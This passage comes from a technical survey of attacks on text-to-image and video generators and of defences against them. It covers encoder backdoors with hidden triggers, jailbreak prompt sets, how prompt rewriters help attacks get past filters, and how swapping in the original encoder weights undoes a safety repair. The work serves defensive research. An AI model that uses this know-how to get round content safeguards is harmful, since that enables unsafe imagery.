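| Flux schnell, long | 33.1 | 32.8 | 30.7 |
| HiDream-Fast, short | 30.3 | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| HiDream-Fast, long | 32.9 | 32.9 | 16.8 |

HiDream-Fast does not use the pooled vector, so an attack that changes only this vector should have no effect on this model. On Flux, removing either encoder lowers the CLIP score by about the same amount for short prompts, which suggests that each can convey most of a simple prompt. But the CLIP score may be too high for images made from CLIP's own vector. On the same short prompts, ImageReward, a score trained on human preferences, fell from 6.2 to 4.5 without CLIP and to 1.5 without T5.

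A missing vector also disrupts the generator less than a misleading one. Jiang and colleagues came closer to testing a misleading vector when they optimized CLIP's embeddings inside Flux, and the images hardly changed. Both results imply that prompts found with CLIP have little influence on Flux through the pooled vector, except perhaps when the prompt is short. HunyuanVideo has a similar layout and may behave the same way. Wan has no pooled text vector.

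*Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) explains that CLIP's training mainly improves the vector at the end-of-text marker, so an embedding search on CLIP normally targets that vector. T5 isn't trained this way, but *SafeGuider* (2025) reports that its end marker also gathers information about the prompt. An attacker could target that position in T5, but the generator would still receive the vectors at all the other positions and could draw the kite from those.

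### Prompts that divide two encoders

A user can easily write a prompt that changes one encoder's output and not the other's. Suppose a Flux user describes a beach in 80 tokens, then adds "a red kite flies overhead". CLIP reads only the first 75 tokens, not counting its start and end markers, so it cuts off the kite phrase. Changing that phrase to "a white cloud drifts overhead" leaves CLIP's vector exactly the same but changes T5's output sequence, because T5 has a higher token limit.

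Changing a prompt can also change its CLIP vector without changing its T5 embeddings. T5's vocabulary has no Chinese characters, so the characters for "sea" and "mountain" both become its unknown token. Two prompts that differ only in which of these characters comes last therefore have identical T5 embeddings. CLIP's tokenizer works on bytes and distinguishes the two characters, so the prompts have different CLIP vectors.

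The result then depends on how much weight the generator gives each encoder's output. In this invented example, c measures how strongly the pooled CLIP vector represents a kite and s how strongly the T5 sequence does, both from 0 to 1. Generator A's kite score is 2c + 6s and generator B's is 5c + 3s. A detector reports a kite when the score is 4 or above.

| Prompt | c (CLIP) | s (T5) | Score on A | Score on B |
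|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a kite | 0.9 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Long prompt with the kite at the end | 0 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Odd string found with CLIP | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

A and B have the same two encoders and respond equally to the plain request, but the odd string works only on B and the long prompt only on A. A study that tested only the odd string would rate A as more robust, although an attacker could make A draw the kite through T5. Real generators may not add the two encoders' contributions this way. If one encoder's output represents a cloud and the other's a kite, a generator might draw one or both.

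### Where the picture draws on CLIP and T5

Stable Diffusion 3 takes per-token vectors from both kinds of encoder, so researchers can compare how the generator uses them in a single image. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (Shin, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) mapped which parts of the image attended to each word.

The paper describes CLIP's attention as concentrated on specific regions and T5's as more spread out. In one example, T5's attention for "blue sky" extended to the ocean, which was also blue. But elsewhere the paper describes T5's attention maps as typically more precise than CLIP's. Both descriptions come from looking at the maps, and the paper gives no separate measurements for the two encoders. The descriptions could both be true if T5's maps outline the right object more sharply but also include weak attention to related areas.

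If CLIP's attention is more local than T5's, changing CLIP's vector for "kite" should mainly affect the kite, while changing T5's might also affect the sky around it. The attention maps alone can't confirm this, because the effect on a patch depends on the value vectors at each position as well as how much the patch attends to it. T5's maps might also look different without CLIP, because each patch divides a fixed amount of attention among CLIP, T5 and the rest of the picture.

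A direct check would replace the vectors for "kite" with those for "cloud", first at the CLIP positions and then at the T5 positions, and compare which parts of the picture change. The number of vectors to replace can differ between the two encoders. Shin and colleagues point out that CLIP's tokenizer keeps "panda" whole while T5's splits it into "pan", "d" and "a", so replacing that word can take one vector in CLIP and three in T5.

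### Backdoors in Stable Diffusion 3

Chen and colleagues retrained one or more of the three encoders in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium so that a hidden trigger in the prompt produced the embedding of a different prompt. Without the trigger, the model worked much as before. They tried every combination of altered and unaltered encoders and looked for the smallest set that worked as well as altering all three.

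| Intended change | Smallest sufficient set | Success with that set | Success with all three altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one object | the larger CLIP encoder | 100% | 100% |
| Change the style | both CLIP encoders | 99.6% | 100% |
| Change an action | both CLIP encoders | 76% | 76% |
| Replace the whole scene | all three | 97.8% | 97.8% |

T5 has about 85 percent of the three encoders' parameters, yet only the attack on the whole scene needed to alter it. Even that attack succeeded 70 percent of the time when only the two CLIP encoders were altered. The judge for objects checked only for the new object, so an image with both the original dog and the new cat would count as a success. The 100 percent success rate for objects therefore shows that the CLIP encoder's content reached the picture, but T5's content may have too.

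Attempts to change the action still succeeded only 76 percent of the time when every encoder carried the new action. Chen and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to how the generator handles spatial relations. If so, an ordinary prompt for the same action might also fail about a quarter of the time.

These results may not hold for models that connect their encoders differently, such as Flux, where CLIP supplies only the pooled vector. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier study turned a dog into a cat on Flux by altering a single encoder, such as T5.

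Backdoors are only indirect evidence about prompt attacks. An attacker who can retrain an encoder can make it output almost exactly the embedding of the target prompt, and can leave the other encoders alone. An attacker who can only write prompts has to send the same text to every encoder, and there may be no text that CLIP represents as a cat and T5 as a dog.

The experiment is more informative about how the generator behaves when its encoders represent different meanings. If a prompt's embeddings from both CLIP encoders fully matched the target while its T5 embedding kept the original meaning, the 70 percent result would be a reasonable first guess at how often the whole scene would change. Prompt searches usually get only part of the way to the target embedding, so the real rate would probably be lower.

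### What a prompt rewriter adds and removes

*HunyuanVideo* describes a prompt rewriter based on Hunyuan-Large, a Tencent language model. It follows written instructions and examples to handle prompts in several languages, simplify complicated wording and arrange the result like the training captions. It then compares the rewrite with the user's prompt and revises the rewrite. The team also fine-tuned the language model on good rewrites to make this step faster and simpler. The training captions can cover background, lighting, style and type of shot, so a six-word prompt may grow into a paragraph.

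Wan's released code has a similar step, called prompt extension, in which a Qwen language model adds detail to the prompt before umT5 encodes it. Users can leave it off, so two studies of the same Wan model may have tested different systems. The *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* describes no rewriter, and anyone comparing that model with the original HunyuanVideo needs to check whether either used one.

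With a rewriter R, the video becomes D(G(E(R(p)), z)). The encoder receives R(p) instead of the user's prompt p, so how it would encode p doesn't affect the video. If two prompts are rewritten to the same text, they produce the same video from the same noise, even if the encoder would have given the original prompts very different embeddings. A rewriter may also turn one prompt into different texts on different runs, which makes an attack that depends on exact characters less reliable.

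If an attacker adds five odd characters to "a red kite over a beach", the rewriter may return "A bright red kite flies over a sandy beach on a clear day", removing the characters before the prompt reaches any encoder. This could make HunyuanVideo look robust to token-level attacks when its encoders are not. But Chen and colleagues warn that such tools can themselves introduce rare strings that stay in the final prompt. A rewriter may also correct a misspelling, restoring a meaning that the encoder alone would have missed.

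Rewriting can help fluent attack prompts succeed. Given "a red diamond of cloth tugging at its string above the sand", the language model that rewrites prompts might infer that the object is a kite and name it. Even an encoder with poor language understanding would then receive a plain request. The system as a whole would have understood the paraphrase, but a study would be wrong to credit the encoder. A filter that checks only the user's text would also miss the word "kite", which first appears in the rewritten prompt.

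A rewritten prompt may also exceed CLIP's 77-token limit, in which case the last details would reach only the language model in HunyuanVideo. If HunyuanVideo behaves like Flux, longer prompts would reduce CLIP's influence on the picture. An attack aimed at the CLIP summary could therefore work on a short prompt with the rewriter off and fail with it on.

Researchers can separate the rewriter's effect from the encoder's by saving each rewritten prompt and giving it directly to a model with a different encoder. Suppose a set of riddles for "kite" succeeds 20 percent of the time with the rewriter off and 70 percent with it on. If the saved prompts also succeed about 70 percent of the time on the second model, the rewriter probably accounts for most of the attack's success. If the rate is well below that, and the second model draws kites just as readily from plain requests, the first encoder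 must have contributed something. Saved prompts would also show whether a rewriter explains why inserted words harm HunyuanVideo less, as T2VAttack suggests.

Image models provide some evidence that changing a prompt before it reaches the encoder can have a large effect. *Inference-Only Prompt Projection* (2026) changes the prompt during generation. Across four datasets and three image models, it reduced the share of inappropriate images by 16.7 to 60.0 percent relative to strong methods that make the model itself safer. The effect may differ in size for HunyuanVideo's rewriter, because its team designed it to improve ordinary videos, not for safety.

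### Safety training in a language model that never replies

Developers train many language models to refuse harmful requests. A rewriter built on such a model may refuse the prompt or leave out the harmful part. The encoder then receives whatever the rewriter wrote, which could be the refusal itself if the software doesn't catch it.

A language-model encoder cannot refuse in words, because the video model uses only the encoder's hidden states. Safety training could still have an effect, because it changed some of the weights that compute those states. This doesn't apply to T5 or umT5 in their usual form, because their developers trained them to restore missing text, not to decline requests.

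*Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (Poppi, Cappelletti et al., 2026) cites research in which adding or removing a single direction in a language model's hidden states controlled whether it refused. A refusal signal can therefore exist before the model writes anything. A chat model's later steps turn that signal into a refusal, but a video generator learned to turn hidden states into pictures, so it may ignore the signal and draw the requested content.

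Safety training may also weaken m, for example by making the states for a harmful request less detailed. The generator would then receive less information, and the video might be vague or tamer than the prompt. Or r might disturb the generator in an unplanned way, since a developer who filtered harmful clips out of the training data would also have removed most of the captions that trigger the signal.

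Poppi and colleagues' experiments bear on the difference between representing harm and preventing it. They gave language models 1,000 pairs of prompts that were nearly the same except that one was unsafe. They averaged the differences between the hidden states within each pair, much as Ring-A-Bell does for a concept, to get a direction v that points from unsafe to safe. They then used harmless prompts to learn how one model's states correspond to another's, and used that correspondence to convert v for image and video models. During generation they added αv to every token's vector, where α sets the strength. They tested the method on several image models and on Wan 2.2, and report that it reduced unsafe output about as well as directions computed from unsafe prompts on the target model itself.

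In Flux, the method changed only T5's output and left CLIP's alone. T5 had no refusal training, yet its vectors distinguished safe from unsafe scenes well enough for the method to use, so an encoder doesn't need that training to separate the two kinds of prompt. The separation alone doesn't protect the model, because with α at zero the generator produces the same output as it does without the method. The result also suggests that the T5 sequence carries most of the unsafe content in Flux, since the pooled CLIP vector still came from the original prompt.

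Several searches found no measurements of how a video model's output changes when its language-model encoder is replaced with a version modified to refuse less. The closest was an informal remark in DreamFast's *gemma-3-12b-it-heretic-v2* that such a change slightly alters the videos of LTX-2, a later model in the LTX line. A proper comparison would keep the generator, prompts and starting noise the same, and would count both unsafe videos and ordinary prompts that the model follows well.

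| Unsafe requests with the modified encoder | Ordinary prompts | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed as often as before | No change | Safety training hardly affects what the generator uses |
| Succeed more often | No change | The original encoder was weakening some unsafe content |
| Succeed more often | Followed better | The modification improved prompt following in general |
| Succeed less often | Followed worse | The generator can't use the changed states well |

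If the result is the same with either encoder, the reason could also be that the generator never learned to draw the content. The comparison therefore needs a concept that the generator can draw.

Another drawback of swapping encoders in a finished model is that the generator was trained on the original encoder's states. NVIDIA researchers avoided this when they compared language models as text encoders for image generation. They kept the architecture of Stable Diffusion 2 and trained the denoising network separately with each encoder, freezing everything else. The same design would work for comparing a language model before and after safety training. If the two versions led to different amounts of unsafe output when swapped in a finished model, but not when a generator was trained for each, the safety-trained states still contained the unsafe content and the generator had learned to use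 it. If the difference remained after separate training, safety training had probably removed or obscured something the generator needed.

Researchers could test this without generating harmful videos. For example, they could train a language model to refuse all requests about kites, use it as an encoder, and count the kites in the resulting videos.

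## Whether hardening an encoder protects every model that uses it

Some defences repair the text encoder, and the repaired version can replace the original in any model that uses it. If attacks transfer between models through a shared encoder, the repaired version should protect every model that uses it.

A repair that protects every model is weaker evidence than it seems that the encoder determines which attacks transfer. If the encoder no longer encodes the concept of a kite, no generator that relies on it can draw one on request, even if differences between generators had determined which attacks worked before the repair. A repair that protects one model but not another with the same encoder would be more informative, because only the rest of the system could explain the difference.

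### How TEA retrains an encoder

TEA, which Farashah and colleagues tested on several image models, retrains the text encoder and leaves the generator frozen. To erase kites, a developer would ask a language model for prompts that mention a kite, such as "a red kite over a beach", and for matching prompts without one, called anchors, such as "a clear sky over a beach". For nudity, Farashah and colleagues used 50 prompts that mentioned it, with five anchors for each.

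Training alternates between two networks. A discriminator, which examines one token's vector at a time, learns to tell whether the vector comes from a concept prompt or an anchor. The encoder then adjusts its weights so that the discriminator mistakes concept vectors for anchor vectors, and the discriminator trains again on the new vectors. The encoder could win by giving every prompt the same embedding, so a preservation loss penalises changes to the anchors' own vectors. The encoder minimises

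λ_adv · L_adv + λ_pres · L_pres,

where L_adv is high when the discriminator still recognises concept vectors, and L_pres is the average cosine distance between the anchors' vectors before and after retraining. The two weights set the balance between erasing and preserving.

The discriminator examines every word in the prompt, not only "kite", because attention spreads the concept to other positions. When Farashah and colleagues restricted the discriminator to the words that name the concept, 11.8 percent of attack prompts still worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 1.1 percent for the full method.

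They also prove a bound on how often the concept can still appear:

R_concept ≤ R_anchor + ½ · d.

R_concept is the probability that a prompt for the concept produces it, and R_anchor is the same probability for an anchor. d measures how well a classifier can separate concept embeddings from anchor embeddings. It is twice the largest gap between the share of concept embeddings and the share of anchor embeddings that any one classifier in a chosen class flags.

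Suppose anchors never produce kites. If the best classifier flags 90 percent of the kite prompts' embeddings and 10 percent of the anchors', ½ · d is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so up to 80 percent of kite prompts could produce a kite. If retraining changes those shares to 52 and 48 percent, the limit falls to 4 percent.

The bound holds because the generator can be used as a classifier. Each embedding has some probability of producing a kite, so a classifier can flag every embedding whose probability is above a chosen threshold. If no such classifier can separate kite prompts from anchors, the two sets must produce kites about equally often.

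Another generator assigns different probabilities to the same embeddings, so a low d for one model doesn't guarantee that another is protected. The bound would cover every generator that uses the encoder only if no classifier could separate the embeddings. TEA's discriminator takes single tokens as input, and Farashah and colleagues checked the outcome on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a linear classifier on averaged vectors. A generator that uses all the tokens together could respond to differences that both miss. The bound also applies to an average over a fixed distribution of prompts, while an attacker looks for individual prompts that still work.

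### From Stable Diffusion 3.5 to Flux

Farashah and colleagues retrained all three encoders in Stable Diffusion 3.5-large, each with its own discriminator. The average success rate of the attack prompts fell from 42.8 to 7.5 percent. It was about 25 percent with DES, another defence that retrains the encoder, and with SAFREE, a defence that adjusts embeddings while the model runs.

TEA, the stronger protection, reduced image quality more than DES. The CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 32.25 to 31.13 with TEA, but only to 32.12 with DES. FID was 11.0 for TEA and 8.9 for DES. The FID scores appear to compare each defended model's images with the original model's, so TEA changed ordinary images more. Erasing Van Gogh's style also affected related concepts, changing images for prompts that named other artists by 0.26 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, compared with 0.46 for prompts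 that named Van Gogh.

Flux uses the same CLIP ViT-L/14 and T5-XXL as Stable Diffusion 3.5, so the team loaded the two retrained encoders into Flux without further training. The table gives the success rates after the repair, with the reduction from the undefended model in brackets. The first two columns of results use NudeNet.

| Attack prompts | SD 3.5-large | Flux | Flux, judged by LlavaGuard |
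|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 5.4% (−88%) | 12.2% (−82%) | 0.3% (−97%) |
| Ring-A-Bell | 6.3% (−83%) | 48.1% (−33%) | 16.5% (−65%) |
| P4D | 10.7% (−77%) | 13.2% (−77%) | 0.8% (−96%) |
| Average | 7.5% (−82%) | 24.5% (−63%) | 5.9% (−78%) |

The repair cut the success rates of the MMA-Diffusion and P4D attacks by nearly the same proportion in both models, although it never involved Flux's generator. This is the best evidence so far that repairing an encoder can protect other models that use it.

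Ring-A-Bell is the exception, at 48.1 percent. Part of that is probably NudeNet flagging clothed people as nude, since the rate under LlavaGuard is 16.5 percent. The way each model uses its encoders may explain some of the rest. Stable Diffusion 3.5 takes many of its token vectors from the two retrained CLIP encoders, while Flux takes all of them from T5. If retraining erased less from T5 than from CLIP, more of the concept would get through in Flux. Researchers could test this by running Stable Diffusion 3.5 with its CLIP encoders switched off.

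DES was weakest against Ring-A-Bell in both models. It cut Ring-A-Bell's success rate by only 13 percent on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 9 percent on Flux, but cut the rates for the other two sets by at least 49 percent on each model. Farashah and colleagues don't say whether they moved DES's encoders to Flux or retrained them there, but the shared-encoder view would predict the same weakness in either case.

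The paper gives no image quality figures for Flux with the replaced encoders, so general damage to its images may have contributed to the fall in attack success. The attack prompts also predated the retraining, so the low success rates don't show how well the retrained encoders would resist a new search for attack prompts.

The team did run a fresh search for attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, after erasing ten celebrities. An attack that used the model's gradients succeeded on 4 percent of 50 images with TEA, 6 percent with each of two other methods that retrain the encoder, and 38 to 92 percent with three methods that change the denoising network. In this test, changes to the encoder were much harder to get around than changes to the denoising network. But retraining an encoder is not enough by itself. Safe-CLIP also retrains the encoder, and 56 percent of the older attack prompts for nudity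 still worked on it.

### A CLIP encoder that tolerates misspellings

Abad Rocamora and colleagues repaired CLIP for a different purpose, to stop small spelling changes from ruining a picture. For each of 80,000 captions, their training procedure looked for a one-character change that moved the embedding a long way. It then taught the encoder to give the changed caption the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one. In symbols, the new encoder E′ minimises

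‖E(p) − E′(p′)‖²,

where E is the original encoder, p the caption and p′ its misspelled version. Because the target is the original embedding, an existing generator can use the new encoder without retraining.

The team put the repaired encoders into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. This is close to a controlled encoder swap, because the generator's weights stay the same. The attacker could change up to four characters and searched for the best changes using whichever encoders the model contained. The changes could not turn a word into another English word, such as "bear" into "beer", because a picture of beer would then be correct. The table gives the average CLIP score between the image and the original caption.

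| Characters changed | SD 1.5, original | SD 1.5, repaired | SDXL, original | SDXL, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 31.8 |
| 1 | 27.5 | 28.0 | 28.3 | 29.4 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 25.2 | 24.7 | 27.1 |
| 4 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 19.1 | 22.5 |

Changing two characters lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's score by 8.5 points with the original encoder and 5.8 with the repaired one, so the repair prevented about a third of the drop. The proportion was similar on SDXL.

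The repair improved the embeddings more than the pictures. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average similarity between the clean and misspelled embeddings rose from 0.33 to 0.73, which means displacement fell by 60 percent, but the loss in CLIP score fell by only 32 percent. This may be partly because the training compares only summary vectors, which can match while some token vectors stay disturbed.

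The team did not study attacks that replace whole tokens, because those often change a sentence's meaning. Protection against damage also does not stop someone from restoring an erased concept. If a developer has edited the generator to ignore the word "kite", an encoder that treats a misspelled "kite" as "kite" helps, because the misspelling no longer gets around the edit. But if the only safeguard is a filter that looks for the correct spelling, the misspelled request passes the filter and the same encoder makes the model more likely to generate a kite.

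### SafeText and the cost to ordinary prompts

SafeText moves unsafe prompts away from their old embeddings without choosing a safe destination. Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, retrained the encoder on 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts by minimising

L_safe − λ · L_unsafe.

L_safe is the average distance between a safe prompt's old and new embeddings. L_unsafe is largest when an unsafe prompt's new embedding is at right angles to its old one. The training never uses the generator.

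In a simplified example where each embedding has two numbers, the old encoder places the kite prompt at (4, 3), and SafeText might move it to (−3, 4), at right angles to its old position. The unchanged generator still draws a kite from (4, 3), so an attacker needs some other text that the new encoder places near that point. SafeText's training objective doesn't rule this out for texts unlike those in training.

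Hu and colleagues found that NudeNet detected at least 98 percent fewer exposed body parts in Stable Diffusion 1.4's images after they retrained the text encoder, both for ordinary unsafe prompts and for three attacks. One of the attacks, SneakyPrompt, searched for prompts against the retrained model itself. The reduction was at least 90 percent on each of five other image models. Hu and colleagues do not report moving one retrained encoder between models, so these results show that the method works on several models but don't establish that one retrained encoder would protect them all.

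They also found that an embedding's direction matters more than its length. When they moved the embeddings of unsafe prompts a fixed distance, changing their direction removed 99.3 percent of the detected content, while increasing their length removed 35.7 percent. This agrees with the evidence that generators respond more strongly to some changes than to others of the same size.

SafeText altered ordinary images less than six other defences did, with an LPIPS of about 0.21 compared with at least 0.50 for the others. But an image can look much like the original and still contain two vases instead of three. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that common quality scores miss such errors. They used TIFA, a benchmark of about 25,000 questions on whether images contain the objects, colours, numbers and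 relations in their prompts.

| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with | TIFA | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.3 | 26.5 | 17.2 |
| DES | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 23.9 | 20.7 |
| Safe-CLIP | 60.1 | 22.3 | 33.4 |

All three defences retrain the text encoder. DES improved FID and lost one point of CLIP score, but its TIFA score fell by 6.2 percent. On prompts about food, TIFA fell by 13 points, while the CLIP score hardly differed from that of other categories. AdvUnlearn and Safe-CLIP lost 17.3 and 21.2 percent on TIFA, but FID and CLIP score already showed clear damage for both. The "illusion" is therefore mostly a problem for DES, the mildest of the three.

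Yousaf and colleagues link the losses to how the encoder rearranges harmless prompts. DES reduced the spread of their embeddings to 80 percent of its original size, so prompts that should lead to different pictures moved closer together. They then added two terms to DES's objective, one to preserve the spread and another to keep similar prompts similar. The TIFA score recovered to 75.4, and the average attack success rate was 1.2 percent, almost as low as with DES alone. Much of the damage is therefore avoidable, at least on this model. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the same modified objective left an average attack success rate of 12.2 percent.

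Their main comparison does not include SafeText or TEA, so the size of any hidden loss in those methods is unknown. There is still reason to suspect a loss in TEA. Farashah and colleagues judged ordinary images by FID and CLIP score, and TEA lost more on both than DES did on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Loading one repaired encoder into many models would also spread its errors. If the repair made the embeddings for two vases and three vases harder to tell apart, every model would receive those less distinct embeddings.

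### Defences for video models

There are no published results for TEA or SafeText on a video model. The closest test is of *VideoEraser*, which changes both the embedding and the denoising process. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran it mainly on AnimateDiff, a video model that adds motion layers to Stable Diffusion and keeps its CLIP encoder.

To change the embedding, VideoEraser masks each token in turn to find the ones that bring the prompt closer to the unwanted concept, then removes the concept's direction from those tokens' vectors. During denoising, it also computes what the generator would predict for the concept alone and pushes the video away from that prediction. Xu and colleagues tested the two parts separately. The first two columns of results show how often a detector recognised the erased concept and unrelated concepts, respectively. The last column shows the average across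 three versions of Ring-A-Bell.

| Parts in use | Erased concept | Unrelated concepts | Ring-A-Bell success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 73.9% | 73.6% | 94.0% |
| Embedding change | 48.4% | 49.7% | 63.5% |
| Denoising change | 11.9% | 60.2% | 39.0% |
| Both | 3.9% | 58.7% | 29.8% |

The denoising change gave more protection than the embedding change and did less harm to unrelated concepts. By itself, the embedding change suppressed unrelated concepts almost as much as the one it was meant to erase. This supports including the generator in defences, but removing one direction from a few vectors is a much weaker defence than retraining an encoder. A fairer comparison would put an encoder that TEA or SafeText had retrained for Stable Diffusion 1.4 into AnimateDiff. The encoder should fit without changes, and the test would show whether a defence made for an image model also protects a video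 model.

Xu and colleagues report that VideoEraser also suppressed erased concepts better than the other defences on LaVie, ZeroScope, ModelScope and CogVideoX. CogVideoX uses T5, so the procedure can adapt to encoders other than CLIP. But VideoEraser computes the concept's direction and the denoising change anew for each model, so these results don't show that a repaired component would protect other models that use it.

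CLEAR erases concepts inside a T5-type encoder. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, tested it on Wan 2.2, whose encoder is umT5, and on CogVideoX. They found that the encoder layer where a concept is easiest to separate from other content varies by concept. Applying the same erasure at a less suitable layer often left the concept in the video.

CLEAR therefore learns the layer and the erasure together. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a dense vector into many features of which only a few are active, processes prompts with and without the concept. Features that are also active without the concept count as shared, and the rest count as specific to the concept. The method prefers layers with a low value of

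log(1 + S_shared / S_specific),

where each S is the total activation of those features. If a layer has 2 units of shared activation and 6 of specific activation, the value is 0.29. If the amounts are reversed, it is 1.39, so CLEAR would choose the first layer. When the model runs, CLEAR rebuilds the concept's part of the vector from the specific features and subtracts it at that layer.

After CLEAR erased the French horn from Wan 2.2, the share of video frames that contained one fell from 70.4 to 7.8 percent, while the best earlier method left 26.8 percent. Xie and colleagues also report better suppression than earlier methods on CogVideoX. The French horn result shows that a change inside umT5 can keep an object out of most frames that a modern video model generates. It doesn't show how the edited encoder would respond to an attacker who searched for new prompts.

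The training appears to need only the encoder's internal vectors, so a component trained on umT5 in Wan should work unchanged in LongCat-Video, which uses the same encoder. Researchers could test this without harmful content by copying the French horn component to LongCat-Video, keeping its strength the same, and counting horns in both models' videos. If the leftover signal still produced horns in LongCat-Video, its generator would be more sensitive to that signal than Wan's.

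The best layer to repair varies by concept, so repairing a single layer is likely to miss some concepts. Covering many of them could require changes at several layers, and each change alters the vectors that later layers receive. A repair also has no effect on a video model that takes its embedding from an earlier layer. This can happen with language-model encoders because developers don't always use the last layer.

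Repairing an encoder also can't block content that enters by another route. The original HunyuanVideo would need a repaired language model and possibly a repaired CLIP. An image-to-video model can take an unwanted object from the user's starting picture. Unlike a filter on the user's text, though, a repaired encoder still applies after a rewriter turns a riddle into a plain request for a kite.

### Restoring the original encoder

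Because an encoder is easy to replace, the repair is also easy to undo. The original CLIP, T5-XXL and umT5 weights are public, and open models usually store the encoder separately from the generator. Someone who runs Flux on their own computer can load the ordinary T5 and CLIP instead of TEA's versions, without searching for an attack prompt. VideoEraser and CLEAR add steps while the model runs, so a user who controls the software can leave them out.

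Farashah and colleagues exclude attackers who change the model's weights. They also leave open whether a little further training would restore an erased concept. Their results therefore apply best to a hosted service, where users can send prompts but can't replace the encoder.

If the weights are open, the generator would need protection too. An edited generator is harder to restore if its developer never released the original, although further training may still recover the concept. A developer who instead trained a new generator with a hardened encoder would also have to remove videos of the blocked concept from the training data. For example, if the concept were kites, the encoder might give "a red kite over a beach" nearly the same embedding as "a clear sky over a beach". A generator trained on kite videos with that encoder would learn to associate them with the embedding for a clear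 sky, and might then add kites when a user asked only for a clear sky.
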